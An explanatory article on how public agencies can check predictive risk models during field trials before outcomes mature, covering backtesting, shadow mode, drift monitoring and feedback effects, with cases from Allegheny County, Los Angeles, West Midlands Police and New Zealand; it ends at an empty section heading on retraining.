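# Running a predictive model in a public agency's field trial before its outcomes are known

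## What is known, and what is not, when a field trial begins?

A predictive risk model is a statistical formula that estimates how likely an event is for a particular person or case. It is usually fitted by machine learning to an agency's own records. Public agencies use these models when they have to ration something, such as rent money, a social worker's visits or a prosecutor's time. Los Angeles County uses one to find residents who may soon become homeless. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has worked with university researchers on one for tenants facing eviction.

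An agency often starts with a field trial, a time-limited use of the model on real cases to learn whether and how to use it. If the model predicts something that may happen within a year, the agency must wait a year to see whether the first predictions came true, and it keeps making decisions about people in the meantime. Other fields face shorter or longer waits. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), card companies can treat most transactions as settled within days, while insurers wait months or years. A lender may need several years to observe its default rate, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The county models discussed here predict outcomes over 12 or 18 months.

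### A constructed county

Suppose that 6,000 residents of an invented county have left jail in the past three years and have some history of mental health needs. At the end of each month, a model gives each of them a risk score, an estimate of the chance that the person will have a new jail booking within the next 12 months (the prediction horizon). The county's outreach team can approach 100 people a month, so it approaches the 100 with the highest scores. The example is based on Johnson County, Kansas, whose model Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, but the figures here are only illustrative.

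The threshold is the score above which the county acts. It is the score of the hundredth person on the list, not a number the county chose on principle, so it might be 0.48 in March and 0.44 in April. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) treats this as normal in government, where capacity fixes the length of the list. An agency could instead fix the threshold and let the length of the list vary, but its budget would then have to vary too.

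Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted event happens. If 60 of the 100 people on a list go on to have a booking, the list's precision is 60%. Whether a given precision is good depends on how rare the event is and on what the agency does with the list. Janey Rountree, who directs the California Policy Lab, the University of California institute behind the Los Angeles model, told LAist, a local news outlet, that the people the model identifies have about a 1-in-4 chance of becoming homeless. That is nearly 3.5 times the rate in the eligible population, based on figures in the California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* (2024). People flagged wrongly are offered money and a case manager, and the same precision would be much harder to justify if they were investigated instead.

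Calibration is agreement between the predicted risk and the share of cases in which the event happens. Of all the people who score close to 0.30, about 30% should have a booking. A model can be poorly calibrated and still have good precision. If every score were halved, the same 100 people would head the list and precision would not change, but the scores would understate everybody's risk by half. That matters little to a county that uses only the ranking, but it would mislead a caseworker who reads "15%" on a screen and decides accordingly.

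Drift is change over time in the inputs, in the scores, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the jail adopts new software and stops recording some charges, the inputs have drifted. If judges stop issuing warrants for missed court dates, people with the same history as before now have fewer bookings, so the relation between inputs and outcomes has drifted.

### Testing on past data

Before launch, the agency has only its existing records. The standard test is to choose a past date, train the model only on what the agency knew by then, score everyone as of that date, and count what happened in the following year. For example, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues tested a model for predicting homelessness in Allegheny County by training it on data up to January 2019 and counting who became homeless between then and January 2020 (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed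 Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024). The Johnson County team repeated this test for every month from January 2013 to May 2018, and kept the last year of its data, up to May 2019, to supply the outcomes for the final test.

Shuffling all the records and holding out a random portion for testing is more common in machine learning than splitting them by date, but it lets a model train on events later than the ones it has to predict. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) warns that this kind of leakage overstates a model's usefulness in the real world. Leakage can occur even when the records are split by date. Early on, the Allegheny team noticed that a flag for whether a resident's age was an estimate strongly predicted homelessness. One data source kept no history and overwrote its age field whenever a programme recorded a person's age, so a recorded age could mean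 that the person had come to a social service after the prediction date.

Tests on past data also use an older version of the model than the one being launched. If outcomes take a year to observe, a model built on 1 January 2019 can train only on cases that started by 1 January 2018, as an appendix to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains. The latest possible test date is also 1 January 2018, because the test needs a year of outcomes too, and the model tested on that date can train only on cases that started by 1 January 2017. On launch day, the county's best evidence therefore concerns a version of the model whose newest training cases are two years old. The gap is wider when outcomes take longer to observe. The California Policy Lab's 2024 report checked the fairness of the Los Angeles model on people from 2019 to have 18 months of outcomes for each of them.

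An agency can still learn a lot from a good test on past data. In Allegheny County, about 2% of tenants facing eviction used homelessness services within a year, but the figure averaged 20% among the 100 whom the best models ranked highest. In Johnson County, 82 of the top 100 in the final test had a new booking, 4.8 times the rate in the whole group. The gains are real but much smaller when the models are compared with a simple rule instead of chance. Ranking Allegheny tenants by how recently they had last been homeless gave 15%, and the Johnson County model did 12% better than a plain count of the previous year's bookings. An agency should know these smaller gains before it pays for a model. Vajiac and colleagues also found a weakness that the averages don't show. One of their two best models identified 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless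 for the first time.

All of this describes conditions when the agency collected the records, and those conditions can change. Johnson County's jail had around 1,100 bookings a month before the Covid-19 pandemic and about 40% fewer during it, a drop that no test on data ending in May 2019 could have predicted. Deliberate changes also make records out of date. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite the term "zombie predictions" for the scores of models that ignore recent reforms, such as changes to bail, and so keep overestimating risk.

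Old records also do not show what staff will do with a score. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending an employment programme for each jobseeker; the caseworkers largely ignored it. In Los Angeles, the obstacle was reaching people. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff tried to contact 1,620 people from the model's list during the pilot and enrolled 335, or 21%.

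The last unknown is the effect of acting on the scores. Past outcomes come from people the agency helped by some other method, or did not help, so they cannot show what would have happened to the same people under the new one. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (2026) describes a model for prosecutors in the Mexican state of Zacatecas that had an average precision of 74% among the top 300 cases in historical tests. The sensible next step it sets out is a randomised trial of the model in live operation, following cases for six months.

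### When the outcomes mature

A matured outcome is the result for a case whose prediction horizon has fully passed. A booking in the second month settles a case early, but only the full 12 months can settle that there was none. If the invented county launches in January and draws a list on the last day of each month, its evidence builds up like this:

| Date | Selections made so far | Selections with matured outcomes |
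|---|---|---|
| 31 January, year 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 31 December, year 1 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 31 January, year 2 | 1,300 | 100 |
| 30 June, year 2 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 31 December, year 2 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

The county makes 1,200 selections before it can check the first list, which matures on the day the county draws its thirteenth. If bookings vary by season, the county needs a full year of selections, which matures only after two years, when the county has made another 1,200.

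Real trials take longer because they must first enrol enough people. The randomised trial in Los Angeles began in February 2023. Since about 65% of the people offered help do not enrol, the researchers calculated that they needed roughly 1,000 who did, and expected to reach that number in mid-2025. With 18 months of follow-up, the results cannot come before 2027, the year that Los Angeles County (2025) also gives. The programme dates from 2021. It gained a specialist outreach team in 2023 and a new discharge policy in 2024, and enrolment rose from 21% in the pilot to 35%. The results will therefore reflect a mix of several versions of the service.

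### Shadow mode, field trial and routine use

An agency can observe outcomes without acting on any scores by running the model in shadow mode, where it scores live cases but keeps the scores from the people who decide. Large payment processors routinely do this before they deploy a new fraud model. Allegheny County did it in September 2022, when researchers produced a list of 100 tenants and left the existing first-come, first-served process unchanged. Over the next 12 months, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. That is close to the 20% from the historical tests, and this time no later information could have leaked into the scores. But this was only one list, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The existing process also gave rental assistance to 12 of the 100, so if the assistance reduces homelessness, the count slightly understates the risk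 these people faced.

With a 12-month horizon, shadow mode requires at least a 12-month wait, and people who need help can go without it during that time. Seventeen of the Allegheny tenants on the list, which by design nobody used, became homeless without ever having asked for or received help.

In a field trial, the agency acts on the model's scores for a limited period and has a plan for learning from the result. In routine use, the scores are part of its ordinary procedure, with no end date and often no comparison group. The invented county could move from a trial to routine use without deciding to, because the outcomes for its first list won't be known for a year, and by then the outreach team will be used to working from the monthly list.

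### Rain and jail bookings

Weather forecasters also wait for outcomes, but the rain falls or does not fall whatever they publish. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, build their account of prediction in government on this point. One policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Write X for the action, Y for the rain and π(X, Y) for the payoff. In slightly simplified notation, the value of doing a little more of X is

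dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The value of an action can be split into two terms. The first is what the action is worth at a given level of rain, and the policymaker needs a forecast to work it out. The second is what the action is worth because it changes the rain, which requires knowing the action's effect on the rain, ∂Y/∂X. For an umbrella that effect is zero, so the second term vanishes and a good forecast is enough. A rain dance has value only through the rain it brings, so only the second term remains.

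The county visits people at risk of jail to try to prevent bookings, much as a rain dance is meant to bring rain. An accurate score can show who is likely to be booked, but not whether a visit would prevent it. If visits do prevent bookings, some predictions will be wrong because the county acted on them, an effect researchers call performativity.

Liu and colleagues suggest that prediction alone could be enough for homelessness prevention in Los Angeles if the cash and support are extremely effective for nearly everyone who gets them. The only problem would then be finding the right people. The Los Angeles trial is testing whether the cash and support are that effective.

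### Three separate questions

It helps to keep apart three questions that agencies and vendors tend to run together.

The model is accurate if it predicts untreated risk well, meaning the chance of the event if the agency does not take the action that the score is meant to guide. Tests on past data and shadow mode give direct evidence of this. Once outreach starts, the outcomes of people on the list no longer show their untreated risk, because the outreach may change them.

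A model's accuracy does not show whether the service helps. Blackwell and colleagues found that people who enrolled in the Los Angeles pilot were 71% less likely to enter interim housing or meet street outreach teams within 18 months than people on the list who did not enrol. They call this an association. Someone being evicted is both harder to reach by phone and more likely to become homeless, and the county's data do not record evictions in progress. On the trial's main outcome, any recorded homelessness, the adjusted rates were 26.6% for people who enrolled and 30.9% for those who did not, a difference too small to rule out chance in a group of this size.

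A service may also help some people more than others, and those at the highest risk may not benefit most. Liu and colleagues cite research on an American scheme that sends unemployed people to compulsory job services according to how long a model predicts they will stay on benefits. The model predicted this better than earlier models did, but predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

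*Does showing the score improve decisions?* Answering this means comparing decisions made with the score to those officials would have made without it, using a waiting list, eligibility rules or their own judgement. In Allegheny County the existing process reached only 12 of the 100 people on the model's list, so using the list would have changed who got help. Whether that change would have been for the better also depends on the second question. An agency with an accurate model and a useful service can still gain nothing from the scores if its staff were already finding the same people or never look at the list.

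## What can be checked before any outcomes arrive?

The invented county can often find out within a day, without waiting for outcomes, whether the model is running as its builders intended. The checks follow the data from the agency's records to the finished list.

*Deployment Model Monitoring and Stability Analysis* (Seeman, 2018) sorts the findings of such checks into errors and warnings. A failure to load the jail's data is an error, and no list should go out until someone has fixed it. A jump in the average score is a warning, which someone has to investigate even though the cause may be innocent.

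### Records, links and recomputed scores

The county can start by counting rows. If the jail usually sends about 1,000 bookings a month and this month's file has 200, something went wrong before the model ran. The county can then check for missing values and impossible ones, such as a birth date in the future. Seeman adds tests based on what a field means. For example, an officer's running total of arrests can never fall from one month to the next.

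A redefined field is harder to catch. If a clinic starts logging phone calls as visits, no values will be missing or implausible, but "visits" will no longer mean what it meant in the training data. Recorded visits per person will jump, and only the clinic's staff can explain why.

Often the best check is to go over some totals with someone who knows the service. Data Science for Social Good's *Tech Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* describes a model that identifies police officers at high risk of an adverse incident, so that their department can offer training or counselling. Its developers checked simple figures, such as the number of officers on a given day, with the police in Charlotte, North Carolina. They learned that neighbouring departments also logged arrests in Charlotte's computer system. The data they had been using to choose models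 therefore included officers from those departments, whose adverse incidents would never appear in Charlotte's records.

Record linkage, the matching of one person's records across agencies, can fail without leaving a gap in the data. According to *Predictive Modelling*, the New Zealand Ministry of Social Development's questions and answers about a proposed child-protection model, a model may miss a child at risk because a relative's records are under another name or someone recorded a name or birth date wrongly. In the invented county, a resident whose ambulance records do not match will appear to have made no ambulance calls. Zero is a valid value, so the system raises no error, and the resident gets a lower score. The county therefore needs to track the share of residents with a match in each data source and compare it with the share in the training data.

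Then the county should recompute a sample of its live scores twice. The first time, it uses the inputs it saved when it scored each case, and the results should match exactly. If they don't, the live system is running different code or a different version of the model than the county tested. Such a mismatch can go unnoticed for a long time, and Allegheny County's child-protection hotline used miscalculated scores for a while. The second time, about a month later, the county rebuilds the inputs from its database as of the original date. A difference here means that some records arrived late or that someone overwrote them, as happened with the age field in the Allegheny homelessness data. The second test is possible only if the county keeps old values with timestamps, which Data Science for Social Good recommends.

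A later reviewer will also need a record of these checks. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reported on an audit of five uses of AI at the US Internal Revenue Service. Managers told the auditors that staff had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five uses had no testing documents.

### The population stability index

To see whether the scores have shifted, the county can compare this month's scores with a baseline, such as those from its final test on past data. Credit-scoring teams commonly use the population stability index, or PSI. Divide the scores into bands. If b is the share of people in a band at baseline and c is the current share, then

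PSI = Σ (c − b) × ln(c / b)

where the sum runs over all the bands. When a band grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the index, which is zero only if all the shares are the same as before. Here is an example for the invented county's 6,000 residents:

| Score band | Baseline share | Current share | c − b | ln(c / b) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
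| Below 0.10 | 40% | 34% | −0.06 | −0.163 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 to 0.19 | 25% | 24% | −0.01 | −0.041 | 0.000 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 18% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| 0.30 to 0.39 | 12% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| 0.40 and above | 5% | 8% | 0.03 | 0.470 | 0.014 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.029 |

Analysts usually read a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift, and anything higher as a large one. The PSI here is below 0.1, but the number of residents scoring 0.40 or more has risen from 300 to 480, and the outreach team draws its whole list from that group.

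The cut-offs are conventions that don't account for how many people the agency scores. Two random samples of 6,000 from an unchanged population would give a PSI of about 0.001 on average, so 0.029 is a real shift. But an agency that scores 100 new cases a month and sorts them into ten bands would see a PSI of around 0.09 from chance alone. The index also can't be calculated if a band is empty in one of the two periods, because the logarithm is then undefined. Seeman raises this objection to a family of similar measures. To avoid the problem, an agency can merge bands or measure how far people would have to move along the score scale to turn one distribution into the other.

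A stable PSI does not show that a model is accurate. If a faulty join gave every resident somebody else's score, the share of residents in each band would stay the same and the PSI would be zero, but the list would be worthless. Seeman therefore recommends tracking individuals' ranks alongside the overall distribution. Tracking ranks would still miss drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when judges stop issuing warrants for missed court dates. A high PSI does not show that a model has failed, either. If the people leaving jail this year really are at higher risk, their scores should rise.

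The county can compute the same index for each input, such as the number of past bookings, to trace a shift in the scores to its source.

### Who is on the list

The county always flags 100 people, so it has to watch the lowest flagged score rather than the number of flags. If that score climbs from 0.48 to 0.60 in two months, either the residents or the data have changed. An agency with a fixed threshold can count its flags, but according to Data Science for Social Good, few police departments can tell how many officers their warning systems flag.

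The group's developers also check how much successive lists overlap. They use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 that share 80 names score 80/120, or 0.67. A completely different list the next day suggests a fault. So does a list that never changes, because people's circumstances change over time. Some models use random numbers in training, so training one twice on the same data gives slightly different lists, and whether the resident ranked 98th gets a visit may depend on chance.

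The county can also compare how often the model flags people from different groups, though without outcomes it cannot tell whether the model is wrong about one group more often than another. A group's share of the population is a poor basis for comparison. Black residents make up 14% of Allegheny County's population, but they were about 60% of the tenants who became homeless in the data that Vajiac and colleagues used for testing. A list that was 14% Black would probably miss many of the people most at risk. A better comparison is between the live list and the lists from historical tests. If women were 30 of every 100 names in those tests and are 15 now, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the county should find the cause before anyone starts calling. In Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare-fraud model, live data revealed group differences that testing had not.

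### The Most Serious Violence model

Comparing a model with its own past cannot reveal a mistake that was already there during testing. West Midlands Police in England led a national project, paid for by the Home Office, to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or a knife within 24 months. The project's model, called Most Serious Violence, could score everyone known to the police. A November 2019 briefing for the force's ethics committee, published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019), described the model as nearly ready for use.

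By the following spring, the project team had found coding errors that made the model unviable. One member of the ethics committee wrote that an inaccurate model could have led to coercive action against people without a reasonable basis. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020), the team replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercion based on the model alone.

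If the police had begun using the model in late 2019, the first full set of outcomes would not have arrived until late 2021. Monthly drift checks would not have helped if the same faulty code had produced both the baseline and the current scores. A better safeguard is to have a second analyst rebuild the training data and test results from the raw records, without copying the original code. The team deserves credit for finding its own mistake before anyone acted on a score.

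The team returned in July 2020 with a reworked version of the model that listed the 100 people at highest risk. The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting it. One reason, according to the minutes, was that the team had not explained why it considered the model's accuracy sufficient (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). The team had argued that the model was more precise than the force's existing decisions, but it called these results early indications. A later committee paper lists the violence work as paused (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2022).

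### The rental-assistance list

Shadow mode tests everything together, from the live records to the real outcomes, but the outcomes can still be hard to interpret. On Allegheny County's 2022 shadow list, 22 tenants used homelessness services within a year. Twelve tenants on the list received rental assistance anyway, including four of those 22, so the whole list's risk without assistance is uncertain.

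The other eight assisted tenants may have kept their homes because of the money, or they may have kept them anyway. As long as assistance does not cause homelessness, between 22 and 30 tenants would have used the services without it, so Vajiac and colleagues call their 22% a lower bound. Excluding the 12 assisted tenants gives 18 of 88, or 20%, but this does not solve the problem, because tenants who apply for help and get through the process may differ from those who don't.

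Research on rental assistance elsewhere does not settle it either. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which payments averaging nearly $2,000 cut homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%, a reduction of more than 90%. If the money had worked that well in Allegheny County, probably no more than one of the 12 would have become homeless, even if all of them would have without it, but four did. Perhaps the payments came too late, since Vajiac and colleagues report that many tenants have already been evicted by the time their turn comes. Or money may not have been enough, a point that Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, makes about people at very high risk in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*.

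Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial that would have separated these possibilities. The county would draw up one list by its existing process and another with the model, then randomly choose who on each list received assistance. Comparing the unassisted people on the two lists would show which method found tenants at higher risk, and comparing assisted with unassisted people on the same list would show the effect of the assistance. But some tenants who had applied and qualified would lose help that they would otherwise have received. The researchers considered instead using people who happened to call the helpline on days when it had no funds.

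In March 2024 the researchers were still discussing the design with the county, and a reprint the following year in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes the trial as being at the same stage. No results appear to have been published. Work on the model continued, however. The project's code page, Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing Entry Into Homelessness through ML-Informed Rental Assistance*, describes weekly lists of high-risk tenants for the county, and the Data-Smart City Solutions article describes a pilot without mentioning randomisation.

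Katy Collins, the department's chief analytics officer, says in that article that many people who received assistance in the pilot are still housed. This is weak evidence that the assistance worked, because 70 of the 88 tenants on the 2022 list who got no rental assistance also stayed out of homelessness services for a year.

### Outcomes that arrive sooner

The simplest early check for an agency that cannot wait a year is to count the same event over a shorter period. Suppose 25 of every 100 people on the invented county's historical lists had a booking within three months. If only eight people on a January shadow list have one in that time, the county knows by the end of April that something is wrong. A normal count would be less informative, because the model might be good at finding people who will be booked soon and poor at finding those who will be booked later.

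Counts over short periods also depend on the season. Vajiac and colleagues chose 12 months partly so that every period would include a winter, when homeless people in Allegheny County are more likely to use shelters. A three-month count for a list drawn in May would cover only the summer, so it is comparable only with three-month counts for lists drawn in May of earlier years.

Substituting a different event is riskier. Researchers in New Zealand estimated that, of the 5% of newborns their model ranked highest, about seven in ten would be the subject of a report of concern by age ten, and four in ten would have a substantiated finding of maltreatment. Reports come sooner and in greater numbers, so a model judged on them looks much more precise. But reports depend partly on who is watching a family, and a model can score well by predicting which families attract attention.

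Allegheny County had trouble with substitute outcomes in another model, which ranks people for supportive housing. The November 2020 version predicted a mental health inpatient stay, four or more emergency room visits, and a jail booking, but not homelessness, according to the county's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023). Allegheny County (2026) reports that the score did not effectively put the people at highest risk of homelessness first. The county added homelessness in a 2025 update. In the data behind that update, homelessness was the most common of the four outcomes, at about 32%.

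### Knowing and not acting

An agency running a model in shadow mode has a list of people it has reason to think are in danger, but does not use the list to help them. This objection stopped a study in New Zealand. The Ministry of Social Development wanted to score all the children born in 2015, about 60,000, and follow their records for two years to see whether the predictions of maltreatment came true. The minister, Anne Tolley, halted the work in November 2014, writing on the briefing paper, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". Her remark became public in July 2015, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

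Russell Wills, the Children's Commissioner, and Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who had developed the model, agreed with her. Wills believed that no ethics committee in the country would accept a study in which nobody intervened when risks were high, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). Vaithianathan expected that some of the children would come to serious harm, and she did not know how anyone would explain that officials had known of the risk since the children were born. She also doubted that the ministry would learn anything from the study that it could not learn from past data.

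The proposal was less callous than the minister's note suggests. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* explains that all the usual services would have continued. Police and social workers would have responded to reports as before, and an independent safety board could have required intervention in cases of very high risk. No ethics committee ruled on the study, because the ministry withdrew its application first. Tim Dare, a philosopher who had written an ethical review of such models for the ministry, defended the proposal in *Anne Tolley's 'lab rats' call inflammatory political rhetoric*.

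There were also reasons not to act on the scores straight away. The new local teams that would have received the flagged families had not yet shown that they did any good. Officials doubted that the teams had the capacity, and a referral might harm a wrongly flagged family.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the agency could do for the people on the list. The objection is hard to answer if effective help is available but unused. Allegheny County, however, had about $3 million a year for rental assistance and roughly 15,000 eviction filings, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing the Risk of Homelessness through Prioritized Distribution of Rental Assistance Resources*. Most tenants would have gone without help whichever list the county used, and the county did not yet know whether the model's list was better.

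The ministry could have learned most of what it wanted to know without waiting two years. Within weeks, a shadow run could have begun to show whether the records arrived in time and linked correctly, whether the model flagged too many Māori children, and how many of the flagged babies other services had already identified. Only the test of accuracy required the long wait. A forward-looking test is worth more than Vaithianathan suggests, because past data can include information recorded after the prediction date, which live data cannot. To run one, an agency could save a dated copy of its records each month and calculate the scores after the outcomes are known. Nobody would then hold a list of children in danger during the wait, but the children would be no safer.

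The ministry instead planned to have two groups of intake social workers decide the same historical cases. One group would have the scores and some training in using them, and the other would have neither. Both groups' decisions would then be compared with those of an expert panel. Such a test can show how staff respond to a score, but not whether the records behind it would be complete and up to date when someone reports a concern about a child in a live case.

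## Why do outcomes mislead once people act on the scores?

A year after its first outreach visits, the invented county can count how many people on the January list had a new jail booking. By then its team has spent months trying to keep those people out of jail. The count therefore reflects both the risk the model estimated and the effect of the visits, and the booking records don't show how much each contributed.

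### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Write Y(0) for what happens to a person without the county's action and Y(1) for what happens with it, where 1 means a booking and 0 means none. Someone with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 would return to jail if left alone but would stay out after a visit. Everyone has both potential outcomes, and the county sees only one of them. If T is 1 for people the team visits and 0 for everyone else, the recorded outcome is

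Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0)

A score that guides help usually has to estimate untreated risk, P(Y(0) = 1 | X) for a person with records X. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that most risk tools instead estimate how likely the event is if the agency carries on as before, because their builders train them on the outcomes that followed the agency's past decisions. These tools understate the untreated risk of people whom the agency used to help successfully.

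### The same count from different causes

Suppose the model estimates untreated risk and correctly gives all 100 people on the January list a score of 50%. The team visits 60 of them, and a visit cuts a person's risk by 40%, from 50% to 30%. The county should then expect 18 bookings among the 60 people visited and 20 among the other 40, or 38 in all. Comparing that 38% with the predicted 50% would make the model appear to overestimate risk, although every score was correct.

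If untreated risk rises to about 66%, perhaps because the police have started arresting people for offences they used to overlook, the out-of-date model still gives everyone 50%. The visits cut the risk to about 40% for the 60 people who receive them, so about 24 of them have a booking, as do about 26 of the other 40. The total is 50, as the model predicted, even though its estimate of untreated risk is about 16 percentage points too low.

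In general, if r is untreated risk, h is the share of people helped and e is the proportion by which help cuts their risk, then

observed rate = r × (1 − h × e)

The county knows the observed rate and h, but it has one equation for two unknowns. With 60 of 100 people visited, all of these fit an observed rate of 38%:

| Untreated risk | Effect of a visit on a person's risk |
|---|---|
| 38% | None |
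| 45% | Cuts it by 26% |
| 50% | Cuts it by 40% |
| 60% | Cuts it by 61% |

Looking only at the 40 people whom the team did not reach can mislead. Their outcomes show Y(0) directly, but they may differ from the others. Suppose people who are hard to find have an untreated risk of 65% and the rest have 40%. The average is still 50%, but the 40 unreached people have 26 bookings, so the model's predictions would look too low. The team can avoid this problem by leaving a randomly chosen hold-out group unvisited.

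Hospitals have the same difficulty with models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments mostly for the patients a model flags, the model's observed precision will be too low, according to *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023). The share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital will look too high, because some of them get help too.

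### The Allegheny County hotline

Coston and colleagues showed how far this can distort a choice between models. They used more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate, to train two models to predict whether a family would be reported again within six months. They trained the first on all the calls and the second only on calls that the county had not investigated, so the second estimated the risk of another report if the county did not investigate.

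Judged on the recorded outcomes, the model trained on all the calls looked better, and the other model seemed to overestimate risk. The researchers then estimated what would have happened to every family without an investigation. They predicted an outcome for each call and corrected the predictions using the errors on calls that the county had not investigated. They gave more weight to uninvestigated calls that resembled the ones staff usually investigate. For example, if staff investigate three-quarters of calls of some kind, each of the remaining calls counts four times. Judged on these estimates, the other model did better, and the model trained on all the calls underestimated risk.

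The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome, and no one can test that from the records alone. Coston and colleagues therefore also looked at which children social workers later placed in foster care, assuming that these were the children at highest risk. With half of all calls investigated, as was then the practice, the model trained on all the calls would have screened out nearly half of those children. The other model would have selected 73% of them for investigation. This check relies on the social workers' judgement instead of the statistical correction, and it also favours the other model.

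Recorded outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. The model of untreated risk seemed poorly calibrated by race when checked against recorded outcomes. The researchers attribute this to Black families having been more likely to receive interventions that reduced their risk. After they corrected for this, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families. An agency that adjusted the model to remove the apparent unfairness would have lowered the scores of families its services had helped.

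### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

A prediction is self-defeating if the action it prompts prevents the predicted event. Scotland's national SPARRA score estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. If that care works, patients with high scores stay out of hospital and the scores look too high. How often this happens is unknown. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that there is nowhere to observe what would happen without the scores, since doctors all over the country can see them.

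A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted event more likely to happen or to be recorded. Suppose the invented county gave its list to probation officers, who began testing the people on it for drugs every week instead of every month. With more tests, more of them would fail one and go back to jail even if nobody was using more drugs than before, and the model would look more accurate as a result.

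The agency may also decide the outcome itself. Some earlier models for child-protection hotlines predicted whether a child would go into foster care. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and social workers can remove a child only after an investigation. A high score therefore makes foster care more likely, regardless of the danger to the child. Feng and colleagues describe a medical version, in which hospitals are more willing to readmit emergency patients whom a model has marked as likely to return.

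Good accuracy after launch can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, so the model separates long from short survival at least as well as before. An employment office that reserved its training courses for jobseekers with good prospects could make the same mistake.

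The measure of separation in that work is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If an agency used to help nobody and now helps people at high risk, successful help lowers the AUC by making their outcomes more like everyone else's, so a fall is good news. If the agency used to help everybody and now helps only people at high risk, a fall is bad news, because it means people with low scores are doing worse without the help. These rules come from a simple model with two kinds of people and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, so an agency that was already helping some people by another method can't apply them directly.

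Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated before and after its launch, it was useless for decisions, because acting on it changed nobody's outcome. The proof assumes that nothing changed except who got treated. In the 66% example, if risk had also risen enough to hide the benefit, the scores could have matched the outcomes before and after launch even though the visits prevented about 16 bookings per 100 people.

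### Outcomes that nobody records

In those examples the agency records an outcome for everyone, but with selective labels it records outcomes only for cases where it made a certain decision. In the usual example, bail, a court can learn whether defendants return for their hearing or are arrested again only if it releases them, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains. For a defendant who stays in jail, that outcome doesn't exist. The data for testing a new model therefore come from the decisions the model is supposed to improve. This difficulty is central to D'Amour (2025), *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

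Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with identical records, and 12 of the 60 miss their hearing. The rate among released defendants is 20%. An analyst who wrongly entered the 40 detained defendants as "did not miss a hearing" would get 12%. If the judge had chosen whom to release at random, 20% would be a fair estimate for all 100. But the judge may have noticed something that isn't in any database, such as relatives who came to court and offered the defendant a place to stay, so the 40 detained defendants could be much riskier than the 60 released. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 would have missed a hearing, to 52%, if all of them would have.

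More data of the same kind would not narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker saw unrecorded information. It gives single estimates only by assuming that the records explain which outcomes are missing. Child protection has the same gap, because the county learns whether it would place a child in foster care only if it investigates. Coston and colleagues therefore predicted new hotline reports instead, which the county can observe for every family.

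### What happens when the agency retrains

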